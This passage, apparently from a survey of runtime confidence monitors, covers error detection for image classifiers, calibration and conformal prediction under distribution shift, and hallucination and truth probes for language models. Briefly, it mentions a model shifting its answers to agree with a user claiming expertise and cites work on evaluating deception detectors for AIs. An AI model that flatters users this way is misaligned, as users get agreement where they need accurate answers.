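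This doesn't prove that the distance contains no additional information, since a good combination could have given it no weight and kept the 92.4%. Gogulapati suggests that the combination method may be at fault, because it fitted error probabilities and did not optimise the ranking. Most of this network's decisions have a softmax value very close to 1, so a little noise from the distance can reorder them. The distance didn't improve the predicted probabilities either, which were about equally good with it (Brier score 0.0535) and without it (0.0533).

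Gogulapati also tested how well the signals support a claim about accepted inputs, which the fourth view requires. The goal was an error rate below 5% among accepted decisions, with 95% confidence across all the rules compared. With 1,000 labelled pictures for choosing the threshold, entropy alone let the network act on 84.8% of the test pictures, while all three signals together let it act on 80.6%. With only 250 labelled pictures, the entropy rule still allowed 70.8%, but the three-signal rule could not be shown to meet the 5% limit. A poor score lets more errors through among the accepted decisions, so proving the limit takes more labelled data.

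### A small gain from what softmax leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran the with-and-without comparison on a much larger scale and got a more favourable result. They start from the fact that the softmax value reduces many activations to a single number. In one of their networks, the last layer before the class scores has 768 activations. For any given input, small changes to these activations in all but one of the 768 independent directions leave the softmax value practically unchanged. Those directions could contain information about errors, although the geometry alone can't show that they do.

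Researchers varied the components of a distance measure one at a time and tested each version alone and combined with softmax. Measuring the distance to training examples of the predicted class, instead of to all training examples, improved the AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax. The softmax value already contains most of the information in a class distance, because training pushes the network to compute its scores from the same features.

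They therefore removed the 512 directions in which the activations vary most and calculated the distance in what remained. For each input, the monitor finds the hundredth-nearest training example of the predicted class, using only examples that the network classified correctly. The monitor then converts both the softmax value and the distance into a share, namely the share of correctly classified validation pictures that look at least as suspicious. It combines the two as

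$$S = w \ln s_{\text{softmax}} + (1-w) \ln s_{\text{distance}}$$

where $w$ is a weight that the developers choose on ordinary validation data. Suppose $w = 0.9$ and both shares are 0.5. Then $S$ is −0.69. If the distance becomes so large that only 1% of correct pictures are as far away, $S$ falls to −1.08, which is the score of a picture with both shares at 0.34. The distance can lower the rank of a confident decision, but softmax keeps most of the influence.

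The researchers tested five networks on ImageNet pictures under 77 conditions, including 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. They also used naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions of the objects. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors in three of the networks.

| Network | Softmax value | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax and remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 42.3% | 85.5% |
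| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 80.7% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 77.6% | 84.1% |

Across all five networks, the combination matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons, and its AUROC was never more than 0.02 points lower. The comparisons are not independent, since nearly all use damaged versions of the same photographs. The losses are also small partly because the combination gives softmax 70% to 95% of the weight. Still, the result held for a network trained without labels, and on another collection with 100 classes the worst loss was 0.04 points.

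The internal signal helped more when the softmax value ranked errors poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same network that differed only in the last stage of training. The version with the poorer softmax ranking gained 0.42 points from the internal signal, and the other gained 0.08. An engineer could therefore use ordinary validation data to estimate whether the extra monitor is worth having. It probably isn't if the softmax value already ranks the network's errors well.

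These results are compatible with Gogulapati's. A simple class distance mostly repeats information already in softmax, and adding it carelessly does harm. A distance restricted to the remaining directions adds a little, provided that the combination can fall back on softmax. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their monitor can't detect an error if the input also looks typical of the wrong class in those directions, as when a dog produces the activations of an ordinary cat.

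## Does a confidence number hold when operating conditions change?

A confidence number always comes from data collected and labelled in the past. An operator needs it most when conditions differ from those in the data, for example in the first fog after a summer of testing, but that is also when the least evidence supports it.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the alarm figures for their pattern monitor will hold on the road, because driving can bring rare events that nobody foresaw and no test set contains. They call this problem "the black swan effect".

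Errors on rare scenes barely change the average error rate, though. Suppose one kind of scene accounts for one decision in 100,000. A test of 10,000 pictures will contain no such scene about nine times out of ten, but even if the network gets every such scene wrong, those errors add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. The average becomes misleading if the scene becomes common, as when someone takes a car to a country it was not designed for, and it is a poor guide if a single error can kill someone.

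### What an alarm means at a different error rate

At γ = 2, the digit monitor had a catch rate of 16% and a false alarm rate of 0.415%. Suppose the network starts to misread 10% of digits instead of 1.19%, perhaps because different people are writing them, while the monitor's two rates stay the same. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions.

| | 1.19% of decisions wrong | 10% of decisions wrong |
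|---|---|---|
| Alarms on wrong decisions | 19 | 160 |
| Alarms on correct decisions | 41 | 37 |
| Error rate after an alarm | 32% | 81% |
| Error rate after silence | 1.0% | 8.6% |

An operator who has learned that no alarm means 99% reliability would now be wrong more than eight times as often as expected, even though the monitor and its settings are the same.

The number of alarms also triples, from 60 to 197, and developers can see this without any labels. If the catch rate $c$ and the false alarm rate $f$ are still valid, the share of decisions that raise an alarm, $a$, even reveals the new error rate:

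$$e = \frac{a - f}{c - f}$$

With $a$ = 1.97%, this gives an error rate of 10%. But we can't tell from the number of alarms whether the two rates are still valid. The same 197 alarms would occur if the network still misread 1.19% of digits and an unfamiliar kind of paper had raised the false alarm rate to 1.8%. The chance that an alarm marked an error would then be 10% instead of 81%. A similar change occurred in the runway study, where strong noise made the internal monitor flag safe pictures more often than hazardous ones.

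### Four kinds of change

Which guarantees still hold depends on what has changed. Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in the labels (label shift) and in the relation between them (concept shift). They treat a new class as a form of label shift, but it has its own row here because methods that correct for class frequencies can't handle a class with no calibration examples.

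| What changes | Example | What can restore a guarantee | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | More driving in fog | Weighting the calibration data | Unlabelled new inputs, all of kinds that occur in the calibration data |
| Class frequencies | More stop signs in a city than on a motorway | Weighting by class | Unlabelled new inputs, with each class looking as it did before |
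| New classes | A sign that no training picture showed | A detector for unfamiliar inputs | An assumption about how new classes differ from old ones |
| The correct answer for a given input | A new rule changes what a sign requires | Continuous correction | New labels |

It is often hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade texts, does not conclude that the relation between inputs and answers has changed merely because one reweighting method fails. The weights are estimates, and errors in them may have caused the failure.

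Ordinary recalibration, such as temperature scaling, is not guaranteed to work when operating conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under shift even where the network keeps some of its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on networks that classify satellite images. With heavy cloud added to the images, one network's expected calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers had fitted the temperature to clear images, so it could not correct overconfidence that appeared only under cloud.

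Ensembles only partly reduced the error. Replacing the network's final stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy. This suggests that developers have to account for changing conditions when they design the network, since adjusting its output later is not enough. Penso tested methods that adapt the calibration to new conditions without new labels, and found that they often fail when the new data differ greatly from the old.

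### Weighting old data to resemble the new

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable. In the earlier example, the prediction sets contain the correct class in every clear scene and in half of the foggy ones. If a fifth of scenes are foggy, coverage is 90%. If the share of fog rises to three fifths, coverage falls to 70%, even though the network and the scenes of each kind have not changed.

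Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration example a weight, which is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Here a foggy example gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a clear one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The p-value of a candidate class then adds up weights instead of counting examples:

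$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s$ is the strangeness the new input would have if that class were correct, $s_i$ and $w_i$ are the strangeness and weight of calibration example $i$, and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new input.

In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the class "unsafe" had a p-value of 0.1, so at an error level of 0.2 the set contained only "safe". Suppose the two largest scores came from fog and the new state is foggy too. The weights add up to 12.5, and the p-value of "unsafe" rises to 3/12.5 = 0.24. This is above the error level, so the set now contains both classes, which is the right response when the network does worse.

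Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. When the test conditions did not shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases. When they drew test cases so that low sound frequencies and a thick layer of slowed air along the wing became more common, its coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%.

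These weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves. In practice, developers can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and derive the weights from its output, without labels for the new inputs. Weights estimated this way gave a coverage of 91.0%. In about 2% of cases, one kind of classifier assigned a probability of 1 that an input belonged to the new data, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the weights.

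An infinite weight reflects a limit of the guarantee, which requires every kind of new input to have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the same condition in its version of the theorem. If all the calibration pictures were taken in daytime, no weighting can make them represent the night.

Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. By the formula that Tibshirani and colleagues use, 1,000 calibration scenes with the fog weights above count as only 500. Some theoretical guarantees are far more pessimistic because they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. A guarantee based on the largest weight treats this calibration set as about 21 times smaller,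 whereas the formula reduces its effective size by less than a quarter.

Estimating weights is much harder for whole pictures than for five measurements of a wing. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a shortcut when one simple cause explains the shift. If foggy pictures look the same as before and only their share has changed, developers need to estimate only that share.

The same method works when class frequencies change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that such changes harm both coverage and calibration, and that weighting can repair both if some unlabelled new data are available. Each class's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). If stop signs made up 10% of the calibration data and now make up 30%, each stop sign gets a weight of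 3. The digit monitor calculation is an example of this method, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes.

### What a detector can't learn from ordinary data

Weighting the calibration examples doesn't help with a class that has none. A monitor would have to recognise such inputs as unfamiliar after learning from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a single method approaches the performance of the best available detector as its training data grow, for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

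The first obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a certain kind of smudge appears in 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting smudged inputs leads to errors on 3% of all inputs and rejecting them leads to errors on 9%, so the detector should accept them. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting them leads to errors on 15% and rejecting them on 5%, so the detector should reject them. The training data contain only familiar inputs and are identical in both cases, so no method can make the right choice in both from those data alone.

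Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible pictures, a random half of them familiar, and the training data contain 1,000 of the familiar ones. Nothing in the training data indicates which of the other 999,000 are familiar. A detector that accepts a quarter of these will accept about a quarter of the familiar pictures and about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones, so its alarms don't help distinguish the two.

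More training data may not help if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that infinitely many combinations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs fit any finite sample. If a tenth of all inputs are unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an average error below 9% for every combination in which the two don't overlap. A detector that accepts every input as familiar has an error of 10%.

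The argument also applies to a network's own error rate. Two possible worlds can have the same correct answers for every picture in a test set and different correct answers for all other pictures. The test therefore gives no evidence about arbitrary new inputs unless developers assume some connection between those inputs and the tested ones.

One assumption that makes detection possible is that unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Nearest-neighbour monitors rely on this assumption, and they fail when it is false, as with the dogs that produced the same activations as cats.

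Even under reasonable assumptions about familiar inputs, a detector may have to reject almost all of them. Suppose the familiar inputs form a region without holes or dents, such as a disc, with 99% of them spread along its edge and 1% inside. From any finite sample, a detector can safely accept only the smallest convex polygon containing the training examples. This polygon touches the disc's edge only at its corners, so the detector rejects at least 99% of future familiar inputs.

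Fang and colleagues also prove that detection without overlap is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so the result gives an engineer little practical reassurance. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the negative results to the ranking of inputs, which AUROC measures.

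These theorems are consistent with the good results that detectors achieve on some image datasets. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that these datasets have convenient properties, such as a clear gap. But the theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of new input, so a developer who claims good detection has to say which assumption it depends on.

### Correcting the error level as answers arrive

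If the correct answers change as well, only new labels can reveal it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each new answer to adjust the error level of the next prediction set:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - m_t)$$

Here ε is the target error rate, $\varepsilon_t$ is the level used at step $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size of η = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

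The share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. If the level falls below zero, the method includes every possible answer, so it can't miss again until the level rises. A level that starts at 0.1 falls below zero after at most 23 misses in a row, though it takes more misses if easy inputs have raised the level first.

The guarantee covers only an average and takes many decisions to become tight. After $T$ decisions, the share of misses is within 181/$T$ of the target, so guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes about 18,100 decisions, or half an hour at ten decisions a second. A method could meet the 90% target exactly by giving a set of every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much prediction error this kind of constraint adds.

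Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily swings in share prices. The ordinary method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept close to 90% coverage over two-year periods. Share prices suit the adaptive method because the correct answer becomes known every day.

A car doesn't get the correct answer right after each decision. People may label its recordings a day later, and at ten decisions a second the car has by then made 864,000 more. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves guarantees for late answers, but some of the error terms grow in proportion to the longest delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes running several copies of a method in turn, so that each copy gets the answer to its last decision before it acts again. A delay of 1,000 rounds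 takes 1,000 copies, each learning from a thousandth of the data, and the limit on the method's excess loss becomes ten times higher.

These results show that the formulas can still work when labels arrive late, but not that late labels are still relevant. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) treats their relevance as the main question. If labels from a foggy morning arrive on a clear afternoon, adjusting the level to them would make the sets needlessly large.

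### Watching calibration over time

Developers can also use labels that arrive late to check whether calibration has been lost. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the control chart, which factories use to detect drift in a production process. The method needs only the forecasts and their outcomes, so it works without access to the network.

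The chart compares the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated with the hypothesis that they are wrong in a specified way, for instance that the true odds are half the stated ones. A forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and half of that is 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. If the event happens, the chart adds ln(0.82/0.9) ≈ −0.10 to a running total, and if it doesn't, it adds ln(0.18/0.10) ≈ 0.60. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't build up a negative total that delays detection of a later problem. The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit, which the researchers find by simulating calibrated forecasts.

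In simulations with one outcome at a time, charts with a false signal rate of 0.5% per step signalled after an average of about 230 outcomes when the forecasts were calibrated, and 28 to 43 when the forecasts were wrong in the specified way.

The researchers then trained a network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any airplanes or birds. The first 3,500 pictures they monitored contained no airplanes or birds either, and the chart, now with a much stricter limit, gave no signal. From picture 3,501 on, half of the pictures showed airplanes or birds, and the chart signalled at picture 3,533.

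Franck and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because new kinds of object will usually appear only now and then, and the chart may then take longer to signal. The result also depended on which error the chart was designed to detect. Two of the four charts missed the change, the one for vehicles that are rarer than forecast and the one for forecasts that are too cautious. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on after a signal, because developers first need to know why the forecasts went wrong.

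All of this requires a label for every monitored prediction, so it matters which decisions people label first. In the digit example, 197 alarms in 10,000 decisions could mean that the network now misreads 10% of digits, or that only the false alarm rate has risen. Labelling ten of the alarms would usually settle this, because about eight would be errors in the first case and about one in the second. People would also have to label some decisions without an alarm to find the errors that the monitor misses.

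## Do a language model's internal signals show what it believes?

The networks in the earlier sections mostly choose from a fixed list of classes or draw a box around an object. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its monitors also have to work without the correct answer, and it is harder to say what the decision is and what would make it wrong.

A language model can word the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability among the wordings. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but writes "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.35 and "France's capital is Paris" with 0.25. The answer has probability 1, but its most likely wording has only 0.4. A traffic sign classifier doesn't have this problem, because "stop" is a single class.

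A long answer can also be partly right. A biography may give the right birthplace and the wrong year, so "correct" has to apply to each claim. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, assess even smaller units, namely entities such as names, dates and citations. Each entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, so a monitor can assess it as soon as the model has written it. However, this design doesn't target errors that connect real things wrongly, such as attributing a real ruling to the wrong judge.

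### Confidence from the model's output

The simplest measure of confidence is token probability. The softmax step gives each token a probability given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Averaging the logarithms corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token with the year has 0.2, the average is still 0.91 per token.

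Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related measure called P(True). The model proposes an answer and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true".

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in models tuned with human feedback, the probabilities they state when asked are often better calibrated than those based on the likelihood of the text. But a model's stated confidence can contradict its own answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed not to know when the words "Do you know the answer?" came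 before the same question.

A third measure, sampling agreement, avoids asking. Developers run the model several times on the same question, with random variation in the choice of tokens, and take the share of runs that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this idea. The method goes back to *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely. They sample ten answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups:

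$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the sampled answers in group $c$. Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other.

Take the question of what the drug sotorasib targets, which Farquhar and colleagues use as an example of a question that models answer inconsistently. Suppose five samples give these answers:

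| Sampled answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | G12C |
| It targets KRAS G12C | G12C |
| Sotorasib acts on the G12C form of KRAS | G12C |
| KRAS G12D | G12D |
| The target is KRAS G12D | G12D |

The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.32 bits. If all five answers had said G12C in different words, that figure would be the same, but the semantic entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy also distinguishes cases that sampling agreement does not. If the last two answers had named two different targets, agreement would still be 60%, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.37 bits.

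The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True) and 69.1% for an entropy that ignores meaning. But a model that has learned a common misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, in the terms of the third view, semantic entropy is the aleatoric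 part of the uncertainty under one fixed set of weights, so it leaves out the epistemic part.

### Reading the activations instead

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden activations as input and predicts something about the text. It is usually linear, meaning it passes a single weighted sum of the activations through the S-shaped curve used in Platt scaling. Developers train it on labelled examples without changing the language model. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right, much like the small networks described earlier for image classifiers.

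Kadavath and colleagues made the best-known early case that models contain usable information about their own reliability. They trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times labeled "knows" and 10 times labeled "doesn't know". They added a new output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

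They then tested whether a model of 52 billion parameters, trained for this on trivia questions only, could predict its success on other tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 85.3% | 0.431 | 0.108 |
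| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 62.4% | 75.2% | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The four training tasks are in the first four rows, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases. Some discrimination carried over to every task, but calibration often did not. On story completion the model gave low probabilities throughout, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

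A high P(IK) doesn't always reflect knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick at random and be right about three times in four. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different texts. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

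### Probes that run while the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model produces it, which sampling ten answers can't do. To get labels, they had a stronger language model with web search pick out the entities in thousands of long answers and check each one. An entity counted as fabricated if the search results contradicted it or gave too little support for it. They trained the probes on about 25,000 answers. Each entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

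The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The adapted probe also makes small trainable changes to the language model's layers.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 71.4% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Long medical answers | 60.4% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| Short trivia answers | 81.0% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| Maths problems | 79.3% | 86.4% | 87.5% |

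The medical and maths problems were not in the training data, and maths problems contain no entities of the kind the probes learned from. The advantage is smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the linear probe's AUROC on trivia was 91.8%, compared with 93.8% for token entropy. On maths, the probe roughly matched semantic entropy.

The adapted probe modifies the network it monitors, which the definition of a runtime monitor doesn't allow. Obeso and colleagues penalized changes to the model's output, which kept the output nearly the same with little loss in detection performance. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that linear probes capture only shallow patterns.

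At a false alarm rate of 10%, the adapted probe caught 72% of the fabricated entities in long factual answers. In an answer with 40 entities, four of them fabricated, it would catch about three of the fabrications and raise three or four false alarms. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the labels contain errors. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

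Obeso and colleagues also let the probe stop an answer whenever a token's score rose too high. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model without a monitor attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Meaningfully reducing the errors also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method is not ready for practical use.

A probe trained on one model's activations also works when that model reads text that another model wrote, with an AUROC typically only two to four points lower. The probe therefore seems to respond to how a model processes a doubtful claim, whoever wrote it. It can't depend on activations that occur only when a model writes a false statement itself.

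### What would make a signal a belief?

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. By these standards, a probe with an AUROC of 90% does not necessarily reveal what the model believes.

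Herrmann and Levinstein reject the objection that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have beliefs. They argue that it confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. Likewise, representing which statements are true may help a system predict text.

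Some researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on it. An economist can pay people according to the Brier score of their forecasts, so that honest forecasts earn the most, but a model can't spend the money. These researchers also thought that models behave in too few ways for their choices to reveal beliefs. That argument has weakened since 2024, as researchers have begun to test models' decisions directly.

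Accuracy means that the signal matches the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Probes that predict errors well best meet this requirement, but it is weak because other properties coincide with truth on any practical test set. Developers need settled facts for their labels, and these also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detects whether most people would accept a statement gets the same score as one that detects whether it is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this concern about its own truth probes, which may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

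Coherence means that the signal is logically consistent. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should give the same value to any paraphrase of that sentence and about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe on common facts and found that its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains part of this failure. They trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer model on statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if those layers represented only that "Paris" and "France" go together,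 regardless of any "not" in the sentence. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing an early probe only on plain statements would not have revealed it.

P(IK) can't be coherent in this sense, because it is assigned to a question, and a question has no negation that should get the opposite value. Entity scores have a similar limit. Obeso and colleagues score a whole maths solution by its highest token score, which is fine for ranking solutions. But if two steps each have an independent 0.3 chance of being wrong, the solution has a 0.51 chance of containing an error, while the rule gives 0.3.

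### Does one probe work for every topic?

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the signal works in every domain. This may be the most important of the four for monitoring, because operators want to apply a probe to claims that nobody has labelled.

Some results are encouraging. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The probes were right 97% of the time, which they couldn't have achieved by recognising phrases about numbers.

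In the same work, probes failed to transfer between two much closer topics. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements were right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because a large first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

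Whether a probe transfers to new statements depends on their difficulty as much as their topic. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 57% on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%, so the model's internal signals did contain the information. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did poorly on two or three operations. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, gave a nearly unrelated probe direction. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

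Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the successes with the failures. They tested probes on statements that are true by definition, in fact, by logic, in fiction or in ethics, and a probe trained on any one kind worked on the others. It did not work on answers that a 70-billion-parameter model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise, where the AUROC was about 55%. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. They conclude that models have both general and specialised truth signals, and that a probe trained on one topic often picks up a mixture of the two.

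Their hypothesis explains why a failed transfer doesn't prove that a general signal is missing. But finding that signal takes examples from all the domains, and a developer may still encounter a new domain that the training data lacked. The amount and form of the training data also help explain other disagreements. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier on the final activations did worse than semantic entropy, and worse still on new datasets, but it had learned from only 400 short answers per dataset. Obeso and colleagues used far more data and found that probes trained on long answers lost less than five points on short ones, while probes trained on short answers stayed about ten points behind on long ones.

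### Does the model use the signal?

A model uses an internal signal if the signal helps determine what the model writes. A probe might predict errors from a signal that is only a by-product of the computation. Similarly, a mechanic can predict a breakdown from the noise an engine makes, though the noise has no part in driving the car.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. They then imagine pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the state worked as a belief.

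Ying and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 factual questions. They moved the model's activations along different truth directions and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer over a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds by about 5% on average. The general direction, which predicted truth across all the domains, lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the general direction also captured agreement with users, which has little to do with factual questions. But the result shows that a direction can predict truth well without helping the model answer correctly.

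Nobody has shown that the model uses the signal the entity probes detect. The probes read the model at 95% of its depth (layer 30 in a 32-layer model), so the model has little computation left in which to act on the signal at that point. The same information may also be present in earlier layers.

An error probe can therefore score highly on accuracy and still fall short on the other three requirements. Its success shows that the activations contain information related to errors. To call that information a belief, we would also have to show that it concerns the claim itself, stays consistent when the claim changes form, and affects the answer.

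### Is a predictive signal enough?

Someone who runs a monitor may reply that it doesn't matter whether internal signals show what a model believes. The operator wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong, which is the question of the fourth view, and labelled tests can measure this whatever the activations represent. Zeng and colleagues require only that confidence refer to something definite, such as whether a chosen action is correct. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree, accepting that trust need not depend on a system's internals if its uncertainty estimates are robust and reliable.

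A more radical reply is that belief is only a tool for prediction, so we attribute beliefs and desires to a system when that helps predict what it will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this pragmatic position, which philosophers call the intentional stance. The rival position requires an internal structure that reflects the believed claim, such as a sentence in some internal language.

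The pragmatic position has the advantage of being testable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the beliefs attributed to a model predict its decisions in screening for chronic kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. On this view, an operator may learn more by asking the model than by using a probe. However, a model's apparent beliefs change with the context far more than a person's do, so a belief attributed in one conversation may not predict behaviour in the next.

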